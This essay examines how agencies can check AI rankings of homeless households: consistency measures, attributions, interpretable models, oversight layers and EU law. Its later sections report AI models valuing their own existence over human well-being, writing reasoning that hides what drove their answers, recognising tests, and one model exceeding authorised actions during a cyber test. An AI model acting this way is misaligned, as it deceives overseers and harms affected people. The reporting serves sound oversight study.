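That paper assumes a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it, but a ranking of homeless households has no right answer until an agency chooses a goal. Whatever the goal, a queue still needs an order, so a model should not put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Statisticians call this contradiction a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counts such triads using a measure that M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith devised in 1940.

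Suppose that a model compares every pair among five households.

| Household | Chosen over | Wins | Pairs among those it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five households form ten groups of three. If a group contains no contradiction, exactly one household in it beats both of the others. The last column therefore counts the groups without contradictions, and it adds up to seven. The other three groups are circular: A, B and E; A, C and E; and A, D and E. For *n* households, where household *i* has *s*ᵢ wins, the number of circular triads is

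*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2

The largest possible number is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 when *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 when it is even. For five households it is 5. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the actual number divided by the largest possible number, so here it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

The choice of E over A causes all three contradictions. If the model had chosen A, the households would have had 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, with no circular triads and a coefficient of 1. These figures would have been the same if it had also chosen C over B. The coefficient falls sharply when a model puts the bottom household above the top one, but it can stay the same when a model swaps two neighbours in the ranking, even if that swap decides who gets the last flat.

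The count also sets a minimum, but no maximum, for the number of mistakes. One wrong choice can create at most *n* − 2 circular triads, because each pair belongs to only that many triads. The share of choices that are wrong must therefore be at least a third of the share of triads that are circular. In the example, three triads in ten are circular, so at least one choice in ten must be wrong, whatever the agency's goal.

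The second check compares the rankings from separate runs using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one run gives A, B, C, D, E and another gives B, A, C, D, E, nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is 0.8. A tau of 0.9 means that 95 percent of pairs keep the same order.

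A model can pass one check and fail the other. A program that shuffled the households at random before each run and answered every comparison from the shuffled list would never contradict itself within a run, so its coefficient would be 1. But tau between runs would be around zero.

### Three models, after a change of prompt

The 2026 study used the same St. Louis assessments and added the records of 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. It compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers had used the year before, with two other small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

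| Group | Measure | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Coefficient of consistency | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Families | Tau between runs | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Young people | Coefficient of consistency | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Young people | Tau between runs | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | Coefficient of consistency | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Emergency patients | Tau between runs | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

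Llama's choices contradicted each other least in every group, including single adults, for whom its coefficient was 0.93. Qwen had the highest tau in every group, but its lead among young people and emergency patients was only about 0.001, which is too small to be meaningful with one pair of runs per model. Qwen's rankings of families show most clearly that a model can do well on one check and badly on the other. They were the most stable from run to run, but about 5 percent of groups of three were circular, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices.

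Agreement between Llama's two rankings of families has risen sharply since 2025, from a correlation of 0.13 in the first study to a tau of 0.88 in the second. Of the two measures, tau usually gives the lower figure for the same pair of rankings, so the change of measure does not explain the rise.

Both studies used the same households and the same Llama model, so the remaining explanation for the different results is the set-up. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompt to make the choices more consistent. The new prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short justification, which they found helped. They also set the models to vary their answers very little. Neither study tested which change mattered most, but much of the instability in 2025 seems to have come from how the researchers asked.

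The new prompt made the rankings more consistent, but it also chose an answer to a disputed question, which is what makes one household more vulnerable than another. It defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years even after receiving help. A model that follows this definition may rank a household that transitional housing would barely help above one that transitional housing would keep housed. The follow-up did not compare the new rankings with caseworkers' decisions or with what happened to the households, so it does not show whether the more consistent rankings were better.

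The models' explanations did not reliably match their choices. Sometimes a model's formal answer named one household while its explanation supported the other, and the researchers used a second language model to determine which household was intended. The coefficient and tau require only the choices, which is an advantage when the explanations may not match them.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest that an agency start with 30 households and compare all 435 pairs. If the coefficient is low, collecting more comparisons will not remove the contradictions. If the coefficient is high but tau is low, more comparisons should help. In their simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, tau rose from about 0.55 for 20 items to 0.79 for 100, because each item was compared more times. A high tau can therefore reflect the amount of data as much as the quality of the model's choices.

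They also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added households, and they infer that the contradictions do not arise mainly between households ranked close together, as is usual. That inference is doubtful because they created the smaller groups by sampling at random from the larger ones, and a random sample has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full group. It remains unclear whether the models mostly confused similar households or sometimes ranked a desperate household below a fairly secure one.

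### Larger and newer models

Newer tests suggest that stronger models can be much more consistent, although none of these tests involved ranking homeless households. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of 500 possible events. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triads (groups of three events) were circular. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similar rate for a model called JEV, with 639 circular triads among 82,160 and a consistency coefficient of 0.97.

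JEV's unstable choices were also easy to identify from its probabilities. Swapping the order of two statements changed JEV's choice in 37 percent of the pairs where it had given its original choice a probability below 0.5, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 0.95. If a housing model behaved the same way, an agency could send the uncertain comparisons to a person.

Large models can still be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long written answers and reported contradiction rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

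Some contradictions may also be more than random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that included choosing whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. For nearly every model and task, the researchers ruled out a single ranking with random errors, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

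They propose that a model's choices often reflect a mixture of several rankings, each of them coherent. This could explain how Qwen produced stable lists from contradictory choices, since averaging thousands of comparisons would give much the same list each time. But a caseworker who asks the model to compare two families gets a single answer, which may follow any of the rankings.

### Consistently wrong

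A model that ranked households alphabetically would score perfectly on both checks, as would one that always put the least vulnerable household first. Reversing every choice a model made would leave each circular triad circular and would reverse the rankings from both runs, so neither the coefficient nor tau would change.

Real models also show consistent tendencies that these checks would miss. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models with coherent preferences valued their own existence above human well-being. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose which of two researchers to help. Gemma, a small model, favoured the one from the richer Global North 85 percent of the time, averaged over both orders of the options.

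A model's steady tendency may also reflect a defensible moral view that the agency does not share. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients needed the same kidney and one had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. The models rated patients about as responsible for their habits as people did (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). Most people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, but the models usually chose at random. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring their allocations closer to people's.

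An auditor can also check consistency by changing a fact that should not matter and seeing whether the result changes, which can catch some steady biases. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) did this with 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, varying the names to suggest different races and genders. The 14 models tested tended to favour ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. An agency that tested a model's ratings and then used it for ranking could miss the bias or expect the opposite one.

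The models also treated racial groups more equally when the test was obvious. When they divided $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, the racial gap averaged $36, compared with $121 when the requests also described different situations, as real ones do. Even the larger gap is small, and Lukk found that the stated cause of someone's hardship mattered far more. Models gave less to people who seemed responsible for their own problems, although in the kidney study they mostly refused to act on blame. This may be because the models in that study were asked directly about responsibility and fairness.

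### Who can run the checks

A caseworker who sees one household at a time cannot run these checks. Even if a model put that household in a dozen circular triads, the screen would show only an ordinary place in the queue. An agency or outside auditor can look for contradictions by running many households through the model more than once.

They should also compare the top 116 families in two runs, because 116 of the 698 families in the St. Louis data received intensive housing help. This would show how many families would gain or lose a place by chance, which neither the coefficient nor tau measures. Even with a tau of 0.9, there could be many such changes if the disagreements cluster around the cut-off.

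An agency can also use contradictions to find cases where human attention could help. If the model ranks one family above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, at least one of those choices is wrong, but the agency can't tell which from the rankings alone. Asking the model to choose again might produce a consistent order that is no fairer. A caseworker who contacted all three families might learn something the questionnaire missed, and could compare them without knowing one much better than the others.

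## Questioning a client and questioning a model

A caseworker who doubts a household's place in a queue can interview the household, but she usually has no comparable way to find out why the model put it there. This is a smaller handicap for anyone who oversees AI than it seems, because questioning a household and questioning a model test different things.

A caseworker who interviews a client obtains independent information about the case and can check whether the model's score fits it. Questioning the model would check its reasoning by finding out which facts it used and how much weight it gave each one. An overseer can do either check without the other.

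### One interview, three possible models

Denise, an invented client, is 58 and sleeps in her car. A machine-learning model scores homeless people from 1 to 10, and flats go to those who score 7 or more. Her file mentions no illness, but in an interview she tells her caseworker that she has diabetes, has stopped taking insulin because she cannot keep it cold, and has not seen a doctor for two years.

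| Model's rule | Score from her file | Score if the file listed her diabetes | What the interview suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives illness a sensible weight | 4 | 8 | Score is too low |
| Treats people who rarely see a doctor as healthy | 4 | 4 | Score is too low |
| Adds points for everyone in her postcode | 8 | 8 | Score is right |

The interview goes the same way whichever rule the model follows. If the score is 4, the caseworker can see that it is too low and override it, but she cannot tell whether the model lacked a record or had learned a bad rule. If the score is 8, the interview confirms it, so she has no reason to suspect that a healthy man parked on the same street would also get a high score.

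This ignorance does little harm to Denise, who gets the flat in all three cases, but it harms people nobody interviews. If a model counts avoiding doctors as a sign of health, it will misrank everyone who avoids them, and correcting Denise's score will not correct anyone else's.

An overseer can correct a model's individual answers without understanding the model, as Allegheny County's hotline workers did when they relied on what callers had told them. The overseer needs to check the model's reasoning when they have no independent information, or when the same fault affects more cases than anyone can check by interview.

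### What a feature attribution contains

The usual way to ask a scoring model why it gave a score is to run a feature attribution, a calculation that divides the score among the facts that went into it. A popular method, SHAP, borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a team. For a model with *n* facts, the share of fact *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

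The sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average score the model gives when only those facts are known. The method adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the score when it adds fact *i*.

Suppose the average client scores 4. Knowing only that a client has been in jail raises the score to 5, knowing only that he makes frequent emergency visits raises it to 6, and knowing both raises it to 10. The jail record adds 1 point if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5. The emergency visits add 2 or 5, so their share is 3.5. The shares add up to 6, the difference between 4 and 10.

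A caseworker who sees "jail 2.5, emergency visits 3.5" gets accurate information about the model, but the display doesn't show that half of the rise comes from the combination of the two. It also doesn't show whether a jail record should count at all, and it can't include facts missing from the file. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that different attribution methods can disagree about the same score.

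Attributions are most useful to someone who has independent information about the client. If Denise's score came with the line "no recent doctor visits, minus 3", a caseworker who had interviewed her and knew why she had stopped seeing doctors could spot the bad rule at once. To a caseworker who hadn't interviewed her, the line would look like a sensible reason for a low score.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

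Mishra and colleagues tested explanations in words on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings, with photographs and specifications, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right on 75 percent of them.

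Half of the participants also got a short explanation of the advice. Independently of that, half saw two extra assessments, one made from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. The table therefore divides the same 240 people in two ways.

| | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65% |
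| Combined assessment only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 63% |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% | 65% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not help them reject wrong advice. People who saw explanations rejected wrong advice slightly less often, though that drop could be due to chance. They followed correct advice 12.3 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 9.9 points for people who saw no explanations, and that difference could also be due to chance. The rise in overall accuracy was only just significant, and even the participants who saw everything were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI.

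The separate assessments reduced corrective overrides. They improved decisions by 4.9 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.1 points when it was wrong. If those rates held at other levels of AI accuracy, the assessments would improve decisions overall only if the AI was right more than about 55 percent of the time. Participants benefited because the AI was usually right, not because they had become better judges of its advice.

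Mishra and colleagues had also made the AI equally accurate whether or not the photographs and specifications agreed. Participants who could see that the two agreed followed the advice more, while those who could see that they disagreed did not change their decisions. The reaction to agreement was understandable, because outside an experiment it is often a good sign when two sources agree. But if a housing model drew on jail and hospital records, both might come from the people whom police and ambulances reach most easily, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed.

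Across all conditions, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of decisions, and fewer than a third of these overrides were corrective. Officials judging families have more training and more at stake than people pricing cars online, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a similar pattern among people who chose an answer before seeing an AI suggestion with an explanation. They switched about half the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, but they also switched about a third of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. They distinguished good advice from bad better than the food-benefit caseworkers did (roughly 56 and 51 percent). Participants with experience of AI accepted good corrections slightly less often (47.1 percent compared with 51.0 percent).

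Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of many experiments, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. In some of the experiments they review, explanations made people rely more on wrong advice than showing the prediction alone did.

There are exceptions. In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues describe, people relied less on wrong outputs when the explanation contradicted itself. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. In both cases, the explanation contained something a reader could fault.

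In the fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could consult the evidence behind an AI's verdict, and some also got the AI's explanation of the verdict. Those who used the explanations more tended to trust the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to trust it less. Both correlations were weak (0.26 for explanations), and sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at evidence. But participants also said they treated faulty logic in an explanation as a warning about the verdict, which they could do because they had the evidence beside it.

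An explanation therefore helps most when it lets a caseworker check facts instead of the model's reasoning. She cannot verify "high vulnerability across several domains", but if the explanation cites "four emergency visits since March", she can look up the record and compare it with what the client has told her.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Language models can go further than an attribution by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A reader cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone, because a plausible argument for an answer looks the same whether or not the model used it.

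In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model gave the suggested answer only with the hint, the hint had evidently made the difference, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length was not a sign of honesty.

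A housing file is full of potential hints. If a previous caseworker wrote "should be a priority", a language model might move the family up the list because of the note but cite the mother's asthma as the reason. An official reading that justification would check the asthma rather than the note.

Such tests may exaggerate the problem, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. Later in 2025, researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints complicated enough that models had to reason to use them. The models' written reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the task cannot be done without it. But a model can choose between two households in one word and then argue for its choice.

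Researchers have observed this mismatch directly by examining the calculations inside models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to explain arithmetic from human text, but had learned to do it in a different way.

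Models do have some access to their own workings. In a later experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. This is a remarkable scientific result, but self-reports this unreliable are of little use to a housing officer.

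These results come from models that developers have since replaced. Stronger models may explain themselves better, but training can also make their explanations less reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that training had exposed models' written reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good to a grader can learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what drives its answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

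People's explanations have the same defect. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. A caseworker's written reason for an override deserves some of the same suspicion as a model's.

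### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that agencies should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model is one whose rule a person can follow, such as a short list of conditions or a points score. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some cases, and users will not know which.

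Rudin also argues that agencies often lose no accuracy by choosing the readable model. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, can draw on more than 100 pieces of information about a defendant. She describes a rule that a computer learned from the same kind of records and that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

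Research on courts gives this some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. They suggest that its advantage is greatest with complex data such as images, sound and text, whereas a criminal risk tool usually works from a few facts like age and past charges. A review they cite found that six pretrial tools ranked pairs of defendants correctly 64 to 73 percent of the time. When the outcome is that hard to predict, a complicated model may not do much better than a simple one.

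Housing and child-protection models use hundreds of facts, so using a simpler model could sacrifice more accuracy there. Allegheny County's housing tool became much better at ranking people by their risk of further homelessness after the county replaced a sum of weighted facts with an average of many decision trees. But the county changed what the tool predicted at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trees. An agency could find out by fitting both kinds of model to predict the same outcome, and it could then publish the difference.

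An interpretable model would have let Denise's caseworker check the reasoning as well as the answer. She could have read that the rule subtracts points from people who rarely see a doctor, and told the county that the rule was wrong. She would have needed permission to see the rule, and Poland's job-centre clerks did not have such permission.

Being able to read a model's rule does not guarantee that people will notice when it fails. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's weights better understood what it would predict, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes about unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, apparently because the extra figures distracted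 them. This is a serious objection to expecting people to correct a readable model case by case, but it does not undermine Rudin's argument for public scrutiny of the rule.

### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor can test an opaque model by copying a client's record, changing one fact, running the model again and comparing the scores. If the record has 30 yes-or-no facts, changing each one in turn takes 30 extra runs per client, or 30,000 for a thousand clients. Changing every pair of facts takes another 435 runs per client. An interviewer can't do the same with a client such as Denise, because she would have to be interviewed 30 times, each time with a slightly different past.

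This method avoids the problem of faithfulness because it tests what changes the model's output and doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. In Chen and Benton's hint test, for example, the changed fact is the hint.

Testing a model by changing facts in a client's record can still mislead a careless auditor. Suppose a model scores anyone with a hospital stay or an ambulance trip at 8, and everyone else at 4. If a client has both, removing either one leaves the score at 8, so the auditor might conclude that neither matters. The auditor finds the rule only by removing both, which lowers the score to 4. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are more than a billion possible records, and the auditor has to choose which ones to try. Some will describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a retirement pension, and their scores are weak evidence of how the model treats real people.

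Language models can give different answers to identical queries, so the auditor must repeat each one. They may also respond differently when a test is obvious, as they did in Lukk's study of hardship requests.

Knowing exactly how each factor affects a client's score does not show whether that factor should affect it. If removing a jail record lowers the score by 3, the record may be a sign of real danger or may reflect the habits of the local police. Finding out which is true requires data on outcomes or knowledge of clients' lives.

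### When clients give wrong answers

Clients' answers are also less reliable than the contrast with opaque models implies. Some clients exaggerate their difficulties because a high score leads to housing, as three of the Los Angeles officials suspected. Others hide drug use or violence at home out of shame or fear. A caseworker can ask for documents or call a clinic, but often has to decide based on the client's word alone.

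An unreliable second opinion is still useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a model and a caseworker each predict whether a client will need hospital care within a year, and each is wrong about one client in five. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time. They therefore agree on 68 percent of clients, and they are wrong about 6 percent of the time when they agree.

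This benefit disappears if the model already uses the client's account. A man who conceals his drinking on the questionnaire will probably conceal it in the interview, so the model and the caseworker will make the same mistake. If they always erred on the same clients, they would agree on every case and still be wrong 20 percent of the time. An interview therefore adds less to a model built on the client's own answers than to one built on hospital records, even if the client seems frank.

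### Who can ask what

Different people tend to carry out the two checks. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, as a radiologist does with an AI-written report on a patient. Systemic overseers, such as developers, watch results across many cases and can retrain the model or redesign the task. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts, and may order the developers to act.

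A caseworker works in the real-time layer, where she meets the client but has a queue of other clients and usually no way to run the model on altered records. Experience with a model does not reliably make up for these limits. The food-benefit caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy, and the Allegheny County hotline workers who reran their tool with altered inputs drew some false conclusions.

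Agencies also have a reason to prevent such experiments, since workers could use them to manipulate scores. Running the tests on copies of closed cases removes the temptation to do so. This approach also suits auditors better than caseworkers.

Auditors and developers can run a model thousands of times to see how changing facts affects its rankings or to measure how consistent those rankings are. But they have only the records, so they could not have learned from these tests that Denise had diabetes.

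Questioning a client and questioning a model each provide information the other lacks. Suppose her caseworker overrides the score of 4 and records why. An auditor adds diabetes to a copy of the file and runs the model again. If the score rises to 8, the county was missing a record, and it should look for other clients whose illnesses it has not recorded. If the score stays at 4, the rule is at fault, and the developers need to change it. The interview alone could not distinguish these possibilities, and without it the auditor would not have known which fact to add. This works only if the override form has space for what the caseworker learned as well as why she disagreed, and if someone reads it.

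### Overseers with nothing else to go on

People who oversee the most advanced AI systems may lack even the caseworker's advantage. They can check some outputs very well, by running a program against tests or verifying a proof by computer. But they also have to judge whether a model would act against its developers' wishes in situations that have not arisen yet. They have no client to interview about that, and much of the evidence comes from the model itself or the company that built it.

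Outside reviewers of Anthropic's work have met this difficulty several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, is unlikely. The argument rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour. The report acknowledges that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also came about as close as a developer can to asking a model for its reasons, by including a review of the risk assessment by its own model, Claude.

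In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

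The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, however closely they examined its reasoning.

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the analysis weak, partly because Anthropic had, for example, counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any important field, supported the conclusion. Like Denise's caseworker, METR had independent information to check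 the answer against.

Querying the model thousands of times is a weaker remedy here than in housing because an advanced language model, unlike a formula that scores households, can sometimes distinguish an audit from a real case. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR warned that this awareness may weaken tests of alignment. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on such tests. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

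Actions can supply some of the missing evidence. During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. Investigators could read the transcripts without having to ask the model whether it would do such a thing. AISI published its own account, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the actions revealed about the model's aims. But this evidence came only after the harm, and the transcripts were stronger evidence of what the model had done than of why it had done it.

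Better access helps reviewers more than it helps everyone else. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep the information from helping rival developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers have METR's reasoning, but little independent information to test it against.

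## European law on human oversight

European Union law treats a person's power to override AI as a safeguard for people who depend on public services. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that computers make on their own. Both laws encourage agencies to use AI as an adviser, although neither requires a person to make every decision.

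### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers, usually the developers, to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets people oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

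A developer can easily provide a button for rejecting a recommendation, but helping a caseworker know when to press it is much harder, especially with a learned model. Making caseworkers aware of automation bias may not help much, since teaching people about it did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka's experiment.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No similar rule applies to decisions to take away someone's benefits.

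An agency that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now support staff in learning about it but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

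Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It does require that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a court might read that as requiring results. On a looser reading, an agency could comply by appointing trained officials with full authority, even if their overrides do more harm than good.

### Which tools the Act covers

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. Point 5(a), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Lawmakers explained in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, that people who apply for such help, including housing assistance, usually depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authorities.

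The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples. They include a system that ranks applicants for social housing, one that divides limited hours of home care, and one that recommends to an official whether to grant unemployment benefit. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular application also counts. All of these are high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Allegheny County's housing tool would almost certainly be covered if a European authority used it. (The county's child-protection tool fits the wording less well, since an investigation is not a benefit that the family has applied for.)

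Some of the Commission's exemptions depend on a person checking the output. A system that summarises medical reports for an official is exempt from the oversight rules because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. This assumes that the official will check the reports even without those rules. But a summary that leaves out a diagnosis looks complete, and an official who has dozens of files and is used to good summaries has little reason to open the reports.

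These examples do not bind the courts. The Commission released draft guidelines on this part of the Act for consultation, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

### A start date that moved

Article 14 does not yet apply to any benefits tool. Its duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

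Tools already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. For those intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system, not just individual copies, so a council that installs a product in 2029 could avoid the duties for more than a year if the product's first customer began using it in 2027.

The exemption could also discourage agencies from improving old models, because a substantially redesigned model would immediately be subject to the new duties. Allegheny County left its housing model unchanged for almost five years even without such an incentive.

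### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice quotes the article in full in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

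Under Article 22 of the GDPR, when an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. The GDPR's recitals list human intervention as one of the safeguards, but recitals are not binding by themselves. A government could therefore let an AI system make benefits decisions on its own if it passed a law that authorised this and set suitable safeguards.

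The word "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions gives agencies an incentive to add a person who does very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that people affected by a decision can lose GDPR protection once a human is involved. If an official approves every recommendation, the agency can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that it need not explain the model's logic. The AI Act partly closes this gap with a separate right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even when a person made the decision.

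### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in general terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

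The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke it, according to another law firm, in Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

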